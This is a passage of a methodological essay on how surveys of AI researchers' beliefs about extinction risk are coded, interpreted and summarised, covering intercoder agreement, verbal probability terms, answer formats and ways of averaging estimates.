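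The UCL result is compatible with ESPAI, in which the median researcher gave extinction or similar disempowerment a 5% chance, because worry depends on how bad and how near a thing is as well as how likely. If a hundred researchers all put extinction at 5% but named misinformation as their main worry because it is already happening, ESPAI's organisers would report a median of 5% and the UCL team would report that nobody's top worry was extinction. Somebody who puts extinction at 0.1% might still name it because everyone would die. A question about "one thing" also gives no information about a person's second worry. Grace, who organises ESPAI, remarks that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about other issues than about extinction, so the UCL result would presumably not surprise her.

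O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. They object that ESPAI's organisers treated researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. The complaint is reasonable, but a survey that avoids probabilities can't be used to show that researchers think the probability is low.

### Moving the boundaries

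The 3.4% also depends on how finely the team divided its categories. Four other codes are close to existential risk:

| Code | Share of answers | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values or under human control | High-stakes decisions by AI that may not share "our interests" |
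| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems | "I think the most interesting one is AGI" |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation | "Eventual disempowerment of humans" |

Together they come to 12.0%, which would put the group at the top of the table, above malicious use at 10.6%. That is a maximum, because an answer could receive up to three codes, and the percentages for all the codes add up to about 137%. If every answer in the group had three of these five codes, the true share would be only 4.0%. The paper's four codes for the ways people use AI badly add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers had at least one of them. The same proportion of overlap here would reduce 12.0% to about 11%, though extinction and loss of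 control probably occur together more often than most pairs, which would lower the share further.

There is a decent case for the grouping. ESPAI's question combines extinction and permanent disempowerment, and in many arguments for AI catastrophe, loss of control causes the catastrophe. Karanam also notes that more people worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI than about existential risk as such.

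The examples are the best argument against this regrouping. "I think the most interesting one is AGI" hardly expresses a fear. A lending system that pursues the wrong goal is an alignment problem but kills nobody, and someone who fears a loss of meaning may expect humanity to survive in comfort. Anyone who regroups codes after seeing the totals can also choose the grouping that supports their view. A sceptic could equally merge the four codes for bad uses of AI, which would put the existential group far behind again. Some answers about malicious use may have been about engineered pandemics, which the 12.0% leaves out.

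Rereading the answers would be better than arguing over sums. At most 446 answers carry any of the five codes, and about 394 carry "malicious use". Two coders could go through all of them in a few days, judging only whether each person fears that AI will kill or permanently disempower most of humanity.

Part of the conclusion would probably survive whatever they found. Even at 12.0%, seven out of eight answers are about something else. Half of the researchers thought AGI inevitable, and even among these, only 5% named what the paper calls "existential risk/alignment", compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't inevitable. It is fair to say that extinction was not most respondents' main worry in the summer of 2024. But the title of Karanam's article asks whether AI researchers are *concerned* about the existential threat and suggests that they aren't, which doesn't follow.

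A code for explicit dismissal would have helped to settle that. One respondent wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and went on to describe people using much stupider AI for their own benefit. The published table lists this answer as an example of malicious use. It is far better evidence for the claim in Karanam's title than an answer that merely doesn't mention extinction, but the table has no category for explicit dismissals.

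### Who did the coding, and who answered

One researcher sorted an initial tenth of the answers into 65 codes. After discussion, the team reduced these to 51, including codes for unusable answers, and applied them to the whole set. They had tried topic-modelling software, which groups texts automatically, but found it unhelpful. Karanam spent a summer reading thousands of answers and says that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Neither Karanam's article nor the paper's account of its method reports intercoder reliability or a second person independently coding the same answers.

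This matters most when an answer could fit more than one code. The team defined "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use and gave malicious use a separate code. But its example of misuse is a tool that "can be misused in the wrong hands", which another coder could easily code as malicious. About 126 answers received the existential-risk code, and moving 37 borderline answers into or out of it would change its share by a percentage point.

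O'Donovan and colleagues compiled a list of 165,226 people who wrote papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, in four categories covering AI, machine learning, computer vision and language. The list is broader than ESPAI's because it includes scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed a random 99,516 of these people and sent two reminders, but offered no payment. Far fewer people replied than were emailed.

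Of the people invited, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and 4,260 were included in the analysis. The paper's response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started. The rate is 5.3% for completed surveys and 4.3% for those analysed. Grace criticises the low rate and the exclusion of a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues explain that they kept only people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form, though it is odd that so many would finish a survey without doing so. They also accept that people who chose to respond are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

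Another 542 people in the analysis left the question about their main worry blank, and the team rightly excluded them from the percentages. It also kept answers of "nothing" (1.4%) separate from answers that didn't address the question (1.5%), though many compilers would have merged the two.

### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, made a plainer mistake in 2016. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question went to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and 80 (41%) replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", and 25% chose "never".

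Etzioni reported the result in *MIT Technology Review* under a subtitle stating that few of the people who should know "believe AI is a threat to humanity". He reasoned that 25 years is beyond the foreseeable horizon, so anyone who chose a later date saw no threat. In effect he coded 92.5% of the respondents as unworried, though he hadn't asked them about danger.

One of those respondents was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI and who had answered "more than 25 years". He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that by Etzioni's rule even Bostrom, whose book on superintelligence had provoked Etzioni's article, would see no threat, since Bostrom also thought superintelligence might take a long time. By the same logic, they add,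 people could ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also note that Etzioni could equally have used the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

Dafoe and Russell are right about the poll, but their counter-evidence also merges two codes. They cite Müller and Bostrom's survey of the most cited AI authors, in which more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was either "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". A future can be bad on balance without any catastrophe, and the mean probability respondents gave to "extremely bad" alone was 8%.

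Etzioni's response, dated November 2, 2016, lists three points of agreement. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He repeated that claims about AI risk should rest on data, and that his article had provided some. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. Otherwise he wrote only that they differed on "many of the details", and did not answer the objection that he had asked about a date but reported the answers as a view on danger.

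A coder could reasonably have put a distant date under a code for urgency. At most, the 20 people who answered "never" could count as rejecting the danger, and only the danger from superintelligence.

### Measuring agreement

Any two coders would apply Etzioni's rule identically, which is why agreement can't show that a rule is valid. A lack of agreement, however, does show that something is wrong, and the usual percentage can hide it. Suppose two coders sort 100 statements into "existential" and "not existential":

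| | B: existential | B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: existential** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **A: not** | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| **Total** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 94 statements out of 100, which looks excellent. But each coder used the label "existential" five times, and two people who handed out five such labels at random would usually agree too. The chance that both say "existential" would be 0.05 × 0.05, and the chance that both say "not" would be 0.95 × 0.95, so they would agree on

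0.0025 + 0.9025 = 0.905, or 90.5% of statements.

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the coders had split the statements evenly between the two labels, the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

*Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI companions, uses this effect to explain why its kappas are only moderate despite high raw agreement. The arithmetic is right, but it isn't very reassuring when the rare category is the one that matters. In the example, the two coders called eight statements existential between them but agreed on only two. Yet both would report that 5% of experts mentioned existential risk, so anyone who compared only their totals would think they agreed completely.

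Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Here the observed disagreement is 6%. The two coders assigned 200 labels in total, 10 of them "existential". Two labels drawn at random from these would differ with probability 2 × (10/200) × (190/199), or about 9.5%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.06/0.095, again about 0.37. Alpha's advantage is that it also works with more than two coders, with missing codes, and with ordered categories, where confusing "slightly worried" with "very worried" should count for more than confusing neighbouring grades. By a common convention, an alpha of 0.80 is good and anything below about 0.67 is too low even for tentative conclusions. Coders should report a figure for every code they make claims about, since good agreement on "jobs" and "privacy" doesn't show that they agree on "existential risk".

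### Language models as coders

A language model can code thousands of answers much faster than a person can, but how well it codes them depends on the task. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for the American Association for Public Opinion Research in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*. In the study most like the UCL survey, researchers sorted people's answers about the most important issue into 50 categories, and the best model was within one percentage point of human coders' accuracy. But only a model given extra training for the task did satisfactorily on German answers about why people take part in surveys. In another study, models classified more posts about the war in Ukraine as neutral than people did. Models with the same tendency on statements about AI would miss mild expressions of alarm.

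More recent comparisons are encouraging. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) took one yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task. The three researchers coded the texts by hand without discussing hard cases, and 13 models coded them using the same instructions. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Models and humans also tended to disagree over the same texts, and clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement among both. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026), a model and five people invented their own codes for 903 survey answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the model's agreement with the people was 0.61, and the people's consistency among themselves was 0.68.

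Yes-or-no tasks are easier than choosing among fifty codes. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had five models and three trained people code teachers' messages to an AI system using a 72-item codebook. They measured overlap as the number of codes both coders chose divided by the number either chose, because with so many codes, nearly all the agreement would otherwise be about codes that obviously don't apply. The overlap was 0.52 between humans and 0.30 between humans and models. Despite the lower overlap, an education expert who compared pairs of codings without knowing who had produced them showed no real preference, choosing the human version 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%.

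The totals hid large differences between codes. For lessons that adapt support to different pupils, the expert endorsed 86% of the disputed human labels and 27% of the models'. For planning an entire lesson, the expert endorsed only 32% of the disputed human labels and 56% of the models'. The human coders had agreed with each other fairly well on that code, which suggests that they shared too narrow a reading of it. This was one expert's judgement, and some of the percentages rest on very few cases, but the differences are a good reason to check each code separately. They also mean that a second human coder at UCL, trained by the first, might have confirmed a mistake.

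Agreement between models has the same weakness. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), a study of engineering students, three models coded 756 answers and gave identical codes to 58.9% of them. The researchers accepted those codes directly, but they say that this establishes reliability and not validity against human judgement.

Small coding errors can also produce false findings. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 coding tasks with 18 models and used the results to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. By choosing among models and a few rewordings of the instructions, a researcher could make 94.4% of non-existent effects look statistically significant. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but researchers can still try different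 combinations until they get the result they want. Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing the model and instructions in advance and reporting every combination tried. They found that 100 human labels used alone protected against false positives better than 100,000 machine labels.

To validate a model for coding statements about AI catastrophe, human coders should first settle the codebook and check that they agree with each other when using it. They then code a fresh sample without seeing the model's answers. This sample can be small for common codes. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) used 30 responses, and alpha was at least 0.82 with the model included as a coder. But if 3.4% of answers are about existential risk, 30 random answers contain about one on average. For a code this rare, the sample has to include extra answers that the model flagged,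 along with a random selection of those it didn't.

Suppose a model flags 126 of the 3,718 UCL answers as existential. People check all 126 and reject 13, which leaves 113. They also read 300 of the other 3,592 and find 6 that the model missed. At that rate of 2%, the model missed about 72 of the 3,592, so the corrected total is 185 and the corrected share is 5.0% instead of 3.4%. Because this estimate is based on only 6 misses, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 7%. The model would have coded nearly 98% of the answers correctly but missed more than a third of the people whose main worry was existential risk.

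## Reading probability words and probability numbers

Coders who agree that a remark is about extinction may still disagree about how likely the speaker thinks extinction is. Many public remarks about AI contain a verbal probability, a word or phrase such as "likely" or "a real chance" in place of a number. Numerical survey answers can also be hard to interpret. A respondent who types "50" may mean "I have no idea", and in one experiment the median answer fell by a factor of 750,000 when the organisers changed how they asked the question.

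### What "serious possibility" meant

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year should be considered "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

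Ten years later, military planners told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. General David Gray, who worked on the assessment, had meant about 30%. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Gray came to believe that the imprecise wording had contributed to the blunder.

Kent proposed giving each term a fixed numerical range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the US intelligence agencies later did the same, with different ranges:

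| | Kent (1964) | Climate panel (2007) | US intelligence agencies (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | "Almost certain": 87–99% | "Very likely": over 90% | "Very likely": 80–95% |
| High | "Probable": 63–87% | "Likely": over 66% | "Likely": 55–80% |
| Middle | "Chances about even": 40–60% | "About as likely as not": 33–66% | "Roughly even chance": 45–55% |
| Low | "Probably not": 20–40% | "Unlikely": under 33% | "Unlikely": 20–45% |
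| Very low | "Almost certainly not": 2–12% | "Very unlikely": under 10% | "Very unlikely": 5–20% |

American intelligence analysts call a 15% risk "very unlikely", climate scientists call it "unlikely", and Kent's vocabulary has no term for it. In Kent's terms, ESPAI's median answer of 5% means that AI will "almost certainly not" cause extinction or anything similar, while a campaigner could call the same 5% "a real chance". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who saw only the words would think they came from different surveys.

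Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers follow it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also consult the panel's definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range printed beside each term. Volunteers read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel meant, taking "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. The definitions did little to correct this, while the printed ranges helped more.

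In 2014 Budescu and colleagues reported a similar experiment with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. When the definitions were available separately, only about a quarter of people's best estimates fell inside the panel's ranges. Even when the ranges were printed in the sentences, only about two-fifths did.

Readers seem to have particular trouble at the low end of the probability scale, which matters most for AI catastrophe. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* re-analyses an experiment in which 924 people each read eight statements and gave the lowest, best and highest probability that each could mean. They left the lowest value blank 24% of the time for "very unlikely" and 11% for "very likely". Some may have meant zero, but someone compiling the answers can't tell.

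Specialists also attach their own meanings to probability words. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a scale with words printed beside the numbers. "Improbable" was at about 15%, but the experts using the scale tended to read the word as 5% or less. The scale also had hardly any room for probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

### "A real chance", "non-trivial" and "can't rule out"

Most people who talk about AI risk aren't using a probability scale, and those who are rarely say which one. The ranges below are rough judgements of what the words mean in ordinary English.

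| Phrase | Range it could cover | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| "Can't rule out", "not inconceivable" | Anything above 0% | No number |
| "Non-trivial" | From well below 1% to perhaps 30% | No number |
| "A real chance", "a real risk" | From about 1% to well over 50% | No number |
| "Big enough to take seriously" | Any level at which the speaker would act | No number |
| "More likely than not" | 50–100% | 50–100% |
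| "Less than one in ten" | 0–10% | 0–10% |

A coder should record an interval when a phrase has the same limits for every speaker, and leave the number blank when the limits depend on who is speaking. "More likely than not" means a probability above 50%. "A real risk", the phrase in the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, could mean almost any probability, since an engineer might use it for a 1% chance of a bridge collapsing and a football fan for a 60% chance of relegation. Kent similarly wanted to reserve "possible" for cases where an analyst couldn't state any odds.

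"Non-trivial" is especially hard to interpret because its meaning depends on the stakes. A 0.1% chance is trivial for rain but not for extinction. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) criticises what it calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", and quotes an argument that 1% credence in a model with extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. If a coder records such an argument as an estimate of 1%, the compilation will contain a figure that the speaker may have chosen only to show that even a small probability would be enough.

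Filling in a missing numerical estimate with the midpoint of a range is worse than leaving it blank. For example, the range of 0.1% to 30% for "non-trivial" has a midpoint of about 15%, so anyone who said only that the risk was non-trivial would be recorded as giving a higher estimate than most AI researchers gave in ESPAI.

Probability words can also imply a recommendation. Karl Teigen and Wibecke Brun found in 1999 that people were more willing to recommend a medical treatment with "some possibility" of helping than one whose benefit was "quite uncertain", although they took the two phrases to mean similar probabilities. "We can't rule out extinction" and "extinction is very unlikely" could both describe a 3% risk, but the first encourages the listener to act. A coder may therefore learn more from the phrase about an expert's priorities than about the probability the expert has in mind.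 That information can be useful. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* cites research on flu vaccination in which a question answered in words predicted people's behaviour better than one answered in percentages. The flood researchers asked homeowners for both kinds of answer.

### Round numbers, fifty-fifty and boxes

Most people round their probabilities, some more coarsely than others. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari used each person's answers to many questions in the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans, to infer how that person rounds. Someone who sometimes answers 35% or 65% probably rounds to the nearest 5%. Someone who only answers 0%, 50% or 100% is rounding far more coarsely, so their 50% could mean anything from 25% to 75%.

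Rounding inflates claims such as "half of researchers see at least a 10% chance". Anyone who believes 8% or 9% and rounds to the nearest 5 will write 10% and be counted. Rounding doesn't remove anyone who believes 10% or more, because 11% and 12% round down only to 10%. If 38 researchers out of 100 believe at least 10%, another 12 believe 8% or 9%, and they all round this way, a survey will report that half see at least a 10% chance. Rounding also inflates claims about how many researchers see "at least 5%", and would inflate a sceptic's claim about how many see "at most 10%".

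Manifold's prediction market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* let people bet on whether the median in the next ESPAI would be above 5%. At one point the price implied a 69% chance that it would. If hardly anyone writes 6% or 7%, the median will be above 5% only if about half the respondents write 10% or more.

Answers of 50% need separate treatment. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many people who answer 50% are using "fifty-fifty" to say that they don't know, rather than that the event is as likely as not. Such answers were more common when people filled in a blank than when they marked a printed scale from 0 to 100.

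For an event that most people consider unlikely, these answers push the mean upwards. Suppose 90 respondents give an average of 8% and another 10 write 50% because they have no idea. The mean is

(90 × 8% + 10 × 50%) / 100 = 12.2%,

about half as high again as the mean among people who had an opinion. The median will usually move much less. The Harvard audience's median range of 40–60%, though, would also have included everyone who meant "I don't know".

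Coders should record both ends of a range. In the 2021 survey of safety researchers, one respondent answered with intervals of 10–50% and 10–90%, and the organiser left that person off the chart, which was better than inventing a single number. Legg's range of 5–50% has an ordinary midpoint of 27.5% and a geometric midpoint (the square root of 5 × 50) of about 16%, but he gave neither figure.

Answer boxes can also influence the result. ESPAI's "extremely bad" question asks respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people tend to spread probability too evenly over the categories they are given, which here would pull every answer towards 20%. But this doesn't seem to explain the worry in ESPAI. In 2023, 38% of respondents put at least 10% in the "extremely bad" box, but 47% gave at least 10% when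 asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment, with a single blank to fill in.

### One in 15 million

The most troubling evidence about numbers comes from a public survey that accompanied the XPT. The organisers recruited 912 college graduates online and asked them for the same extinction probabilities they had asked of experts and superforecasters. The public's medians fell between those of the two groups. In a follow-up, the organisers showed people from the same sample about ten known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then completed the phrase "1 in X".

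| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Public, ordinary format | Public, with examples and "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| From AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first of the public's medians fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by 600,000. Both changes are far larger than any disagreement between sceptics and worried experts.

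People may overstate small probabilities when they give them as percentages. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, thinks that people often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. He recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked whether her optimism about AI meant a zero chance of extinction. She replied that it was "maybe like 15%". Khan seems to have used 15% to mean "low".

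Polls on other subjects show a similar problem. In one widely shared poll, Americans' estimates seemed to imply that a fifth of the population is transgender. *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025) says that literally nobody believes this. People asked for percentages tend to overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones, and they may do the same with small probabilities. The public's percentages also vary between surveys. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports a median of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common single answer was about 1%, while the XPT survey's median was 2%.

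The other interpretation is that the examples pulled the answers down. After reading about lightning and newborns becoming president, respondents might have looked for something equally rare. The organisers checked this by removing the lowest examples and asking again, and several people chose the new lowest number on the list. Karger points out that this result is also ambiguous. These people may have been badly miscalibrated, or they may have been trying to say that the risk is very low in the only way the question allowed.

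The "1 in X" format probably can't explain so large a fall by itself. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* found that asking how often avalanches would occur out of 100 slopes or days sometimes produced lower averages than asking for a percentage, but the difference was nowhere near several hundred thousandfold. Denes-Raj and colleagues found that people judge a 1 in 20 chance to be smaller than a 10 in 200 chance, although the two are equal. If that applied here, the "1 in X" format would raise estimates instead of lowering them, because people would need a smaller X to express the same worry.

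Examples can also raise estimates and make them more accurate. In the same interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This was a single demonstration, and Karger said that nobody yet knew whether examples help on average.

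The very low answers also fail a simple plausibility check. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its chance of dying out over 78 years would be roughly 1 in 13,000. An answer of 1 in 15 million implies that humanity, even with nuclear weapons and laboratories, is over a thousand times less likely to die out than a typical mammal species. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but it is hard to believe that this makes them a thousand times safer. The experiment shows that the public's 5% was fragile, but not that 1 in 15 million was closer to the truth or to what people believed.

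### Could AI researchers' 5% mean something tiny?

Grace argues that rounding can't turn a tiny estimate into 5%. A respondent whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0% or 1%. Many ESPAI respondents also gave 10% or more, and if 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear what 10% or 50% would mean. Grace would also expect people who have thought a lot about the subject to have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates, but in ESPAI their estimates are similar to other people's or somewhat higher. Grace knew of only one observation of the "1 in X" effect, and notes that even if the effect is real, the lower answers aren't necessarily more reliable.

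Her point about rounding is correct, but it doesn't apply to someone who uses a percentage as Khan seems to have done. A person who says "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I take it seriously" had no smaller number to round. Her point about the distribution is stronger. Researchers used the whole scale, and it would be strange if nearly all of them had overstated their beliefs so drastically.

People who forecast regularly do use percentages well below 1%. In the ordinary format, the XPT's superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million. LEAP's experts gave 0.08% to an AI catastrophe by 2030 under slow progress. In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that the effect would be weaker among experts, because most already had views on the subject, and among superforecasters, because they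 are more used to thinking in probabilities. Another commenter replied that a weaker effect could still be large. If experts' estimates fell only a thousandfold, an AI expert's 3% would become about 1 in 33,000.

Examples can influence experts too. The background material for the XPT's questions on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%. That list may have influenced the AI experts' median of 3%, just as the lightning example may have influenced the public's 1 in 30 million.

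As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the experiment among AI researchers. Karger said in 2024 that the institute hadn't tried the format on experts or superforecasters, and described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on questions with known answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking about rare events produce more accurate answers than others. One of LEAP's authors said in a November 2025 reply to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the panel includes tests of framing and of how organisers collect the forecasts, and that results would follow.

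A cheap experiment could settle whether the answer format or the examples lower the estimates. Organisers could randomly assign AI researchers to answer as a percentage or as "1 in X", and to see no examples, rare ones such as being struck by lightning, or common ones such as rolling a six. If the format lowers estimates, "1 in X" answers will be lower than percentages even without examples. If the examples do, percentages will also fall when researchers see rare examples, and "1 in X" answers will stay high when they don't.

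### Beliefs that exist only when somebody asks

A more basic objection is that many researchers have no numerical belief about AI catastrophe until they answer a survey. They may have only read a few articles and felt uneasy. They then construct a number from whatever is at hand, including the question's wording, the answer boxes and the examples, so the number changes when these do. ESPAI's forecasts for machines doing every "task" and every "occupation" are 69 years apart, which is what one would expect if respondents had no settled forecast of either.

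Karger and Grace both answer that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. A government that rushes or restricts a technology is acting on a guess about how much harm the technology will do. Grace would rather have the guesses of many informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

This is a good reason to ask for numbers, but a decision reveals much less about someone's probability estimate than a stated number does. Suppose a government spends $100 million on a programme that would halve the risk of a catastrophe whose damage it values at $1 trillion. If *p* is the risk, the expected benefit is *p* × 0.5 × $1 trillion, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. An official who approves the programme on these grounds must think the risk is at least that high. The approval rules out an estimate of 1 in 30 million, at which the expected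 benefit would be about $17,000, but it is consistent with both 0.1% and 5%.

Numbers that people produce only when asked can still be informative. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) had participants state a probability each time they traded on a geopolitical event. When combined with a suitable method, these stated probabilities were at least as accurate as the market's prices. But those events resolved soon and involved governments and elections that the traders could read about. No one knows whether the result extends to a researcher's first estimate of the probability of extinction.

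### Asking for numbers and recording words

The following rules would make survey answers easier to interpret.

- Accept decimals, and show each answer in both forms before the respondent confirms it: "You entered 0.1%, which is 1 in 1,000."
- Randomise the format and report each version separately. If there are examples, include common events as well as rare ones.
- After a 50, ask whether the respondent thinks the event is as likely as not or is simply unsure. The Health and Retirement Study has used a follow-up question of this kind.
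- Offer "I have no estimate" as an answer, and publish how many people choose it.
- For small probabilities, consider a few yes-or-no comparisons, such as "Is the chance at least 1 in 1,000?" and "At least 1 in 100?", in random order. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) imagines a hundred such questions about an AI crisis, though four or five would be enough to show whether somebody's 5% is a disguised one-in-a-million.
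- Include some rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings, to see which respondents can handle small probabilities and which format helps them.

When a statement contains no number, the compiler should copy the phrase exactly and keep separate columns for a lower and an upper limit, filling in only the limits that the words set. Hinton's "not inconceivable" would leave both columns blank, since it excludes only zero. The compiler shouldn't use Kent's scale or the climate panel's to convert a phrase to numbers unless the speaker was using that scale. When sending the entry to the speaker for confirmation, the compiler can also ask for a number, but should record it in a new row, because somebody who said "a real risk" in 2023 and "about 5%" in 2026 may have changed their mind.

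## Combining the answers and reporting them

Suppose five experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. A compiler who wants one number for the group can report 13.2%, 5% or 3.5%, depending on which standard method they use to combine the answers.

The mean is

(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 50) / 5 = 13.2%.

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The third figure is the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 10% becomes 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. To combine the five answers, the compiler multiplies their odds and takes the fifth root:

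(0.0010 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.1111 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.036.

These odds convert to a probability of 0.036/1.036, or about 3.5%. Forecasters also call the method averaging the log odds, because averaging logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the odds and taking a root.

### What each method assumes

A single expert supplies 10 of the mean's 13.2 points. The table shows what happens when one person changes their answer.

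| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 50% becomes 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 0.1% becomes one in a million | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% becomes 0% | 13.2% | 5% | 0% |

Changing a low answer to a minuscule one barely affects the mean but can greatly reduce the geometric mean. Some of the XPT's forecasters answered exactly zero for extinction from AI, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. A compiler who wants to use the geometric mean therefore has to replace those zeros with some tiny number, and the choice of number affects the result.

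The mean makes sense if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it for this reason and because it gives consistent results. Suppose three experts consider three possible outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The mean for each outcome is 33.3%, and the three add up to 100%. The geometric mean of the odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The median for each outcome is 25%, for a total of only 75%. The medians for ESPAI's five outcomes may not add up to 100% either.

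In the comments on the same essay, a critic gives a good counterexample in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is 1 in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying. Other commenters point out that on the forecasting site Metaculus, medians and log odds have consistently been more accurate than means, though only slightly. On 847 questions with known answers, the average squared error was 0.130 for log odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. It isn't obvious that the same ranking would hold for extinction, where no one can check whether an extreme answer reflects knowledge or carelessness.

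The best method also depends on what the number is for. Suppose one engineer sees a 10% chance that a dam will fail tonight and another sees a one-in-a-billion chance. The mean is 5%, and the geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 95,000. People living below the dam should leave, because the worried engineer may well have noticed something. For decisions about very costly events, the mean is usually the safer choice, provided that every panelist's estimate is credible. The median is better for describing a typical expert's belief. The geometric mean suits experts who are careful enough with small probabilities to mean "one in a million" literally, but the XPT's "1 in X" experiment makes it hard to assume that survey respondents are this careful.

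### 5% or 16.2%

On ESPAI's plainest extinction question in 2023, a sceptic can quote the median of 5%, or one in twenty, and a campaigner the mean of 16.2%, or about one in six. Both figures come from the same 1,321 answers. Nobody in the lower half of the group answered above 5%, so the upper half must have averaged at least

2 × 16.2 − 5 = 27.4%.

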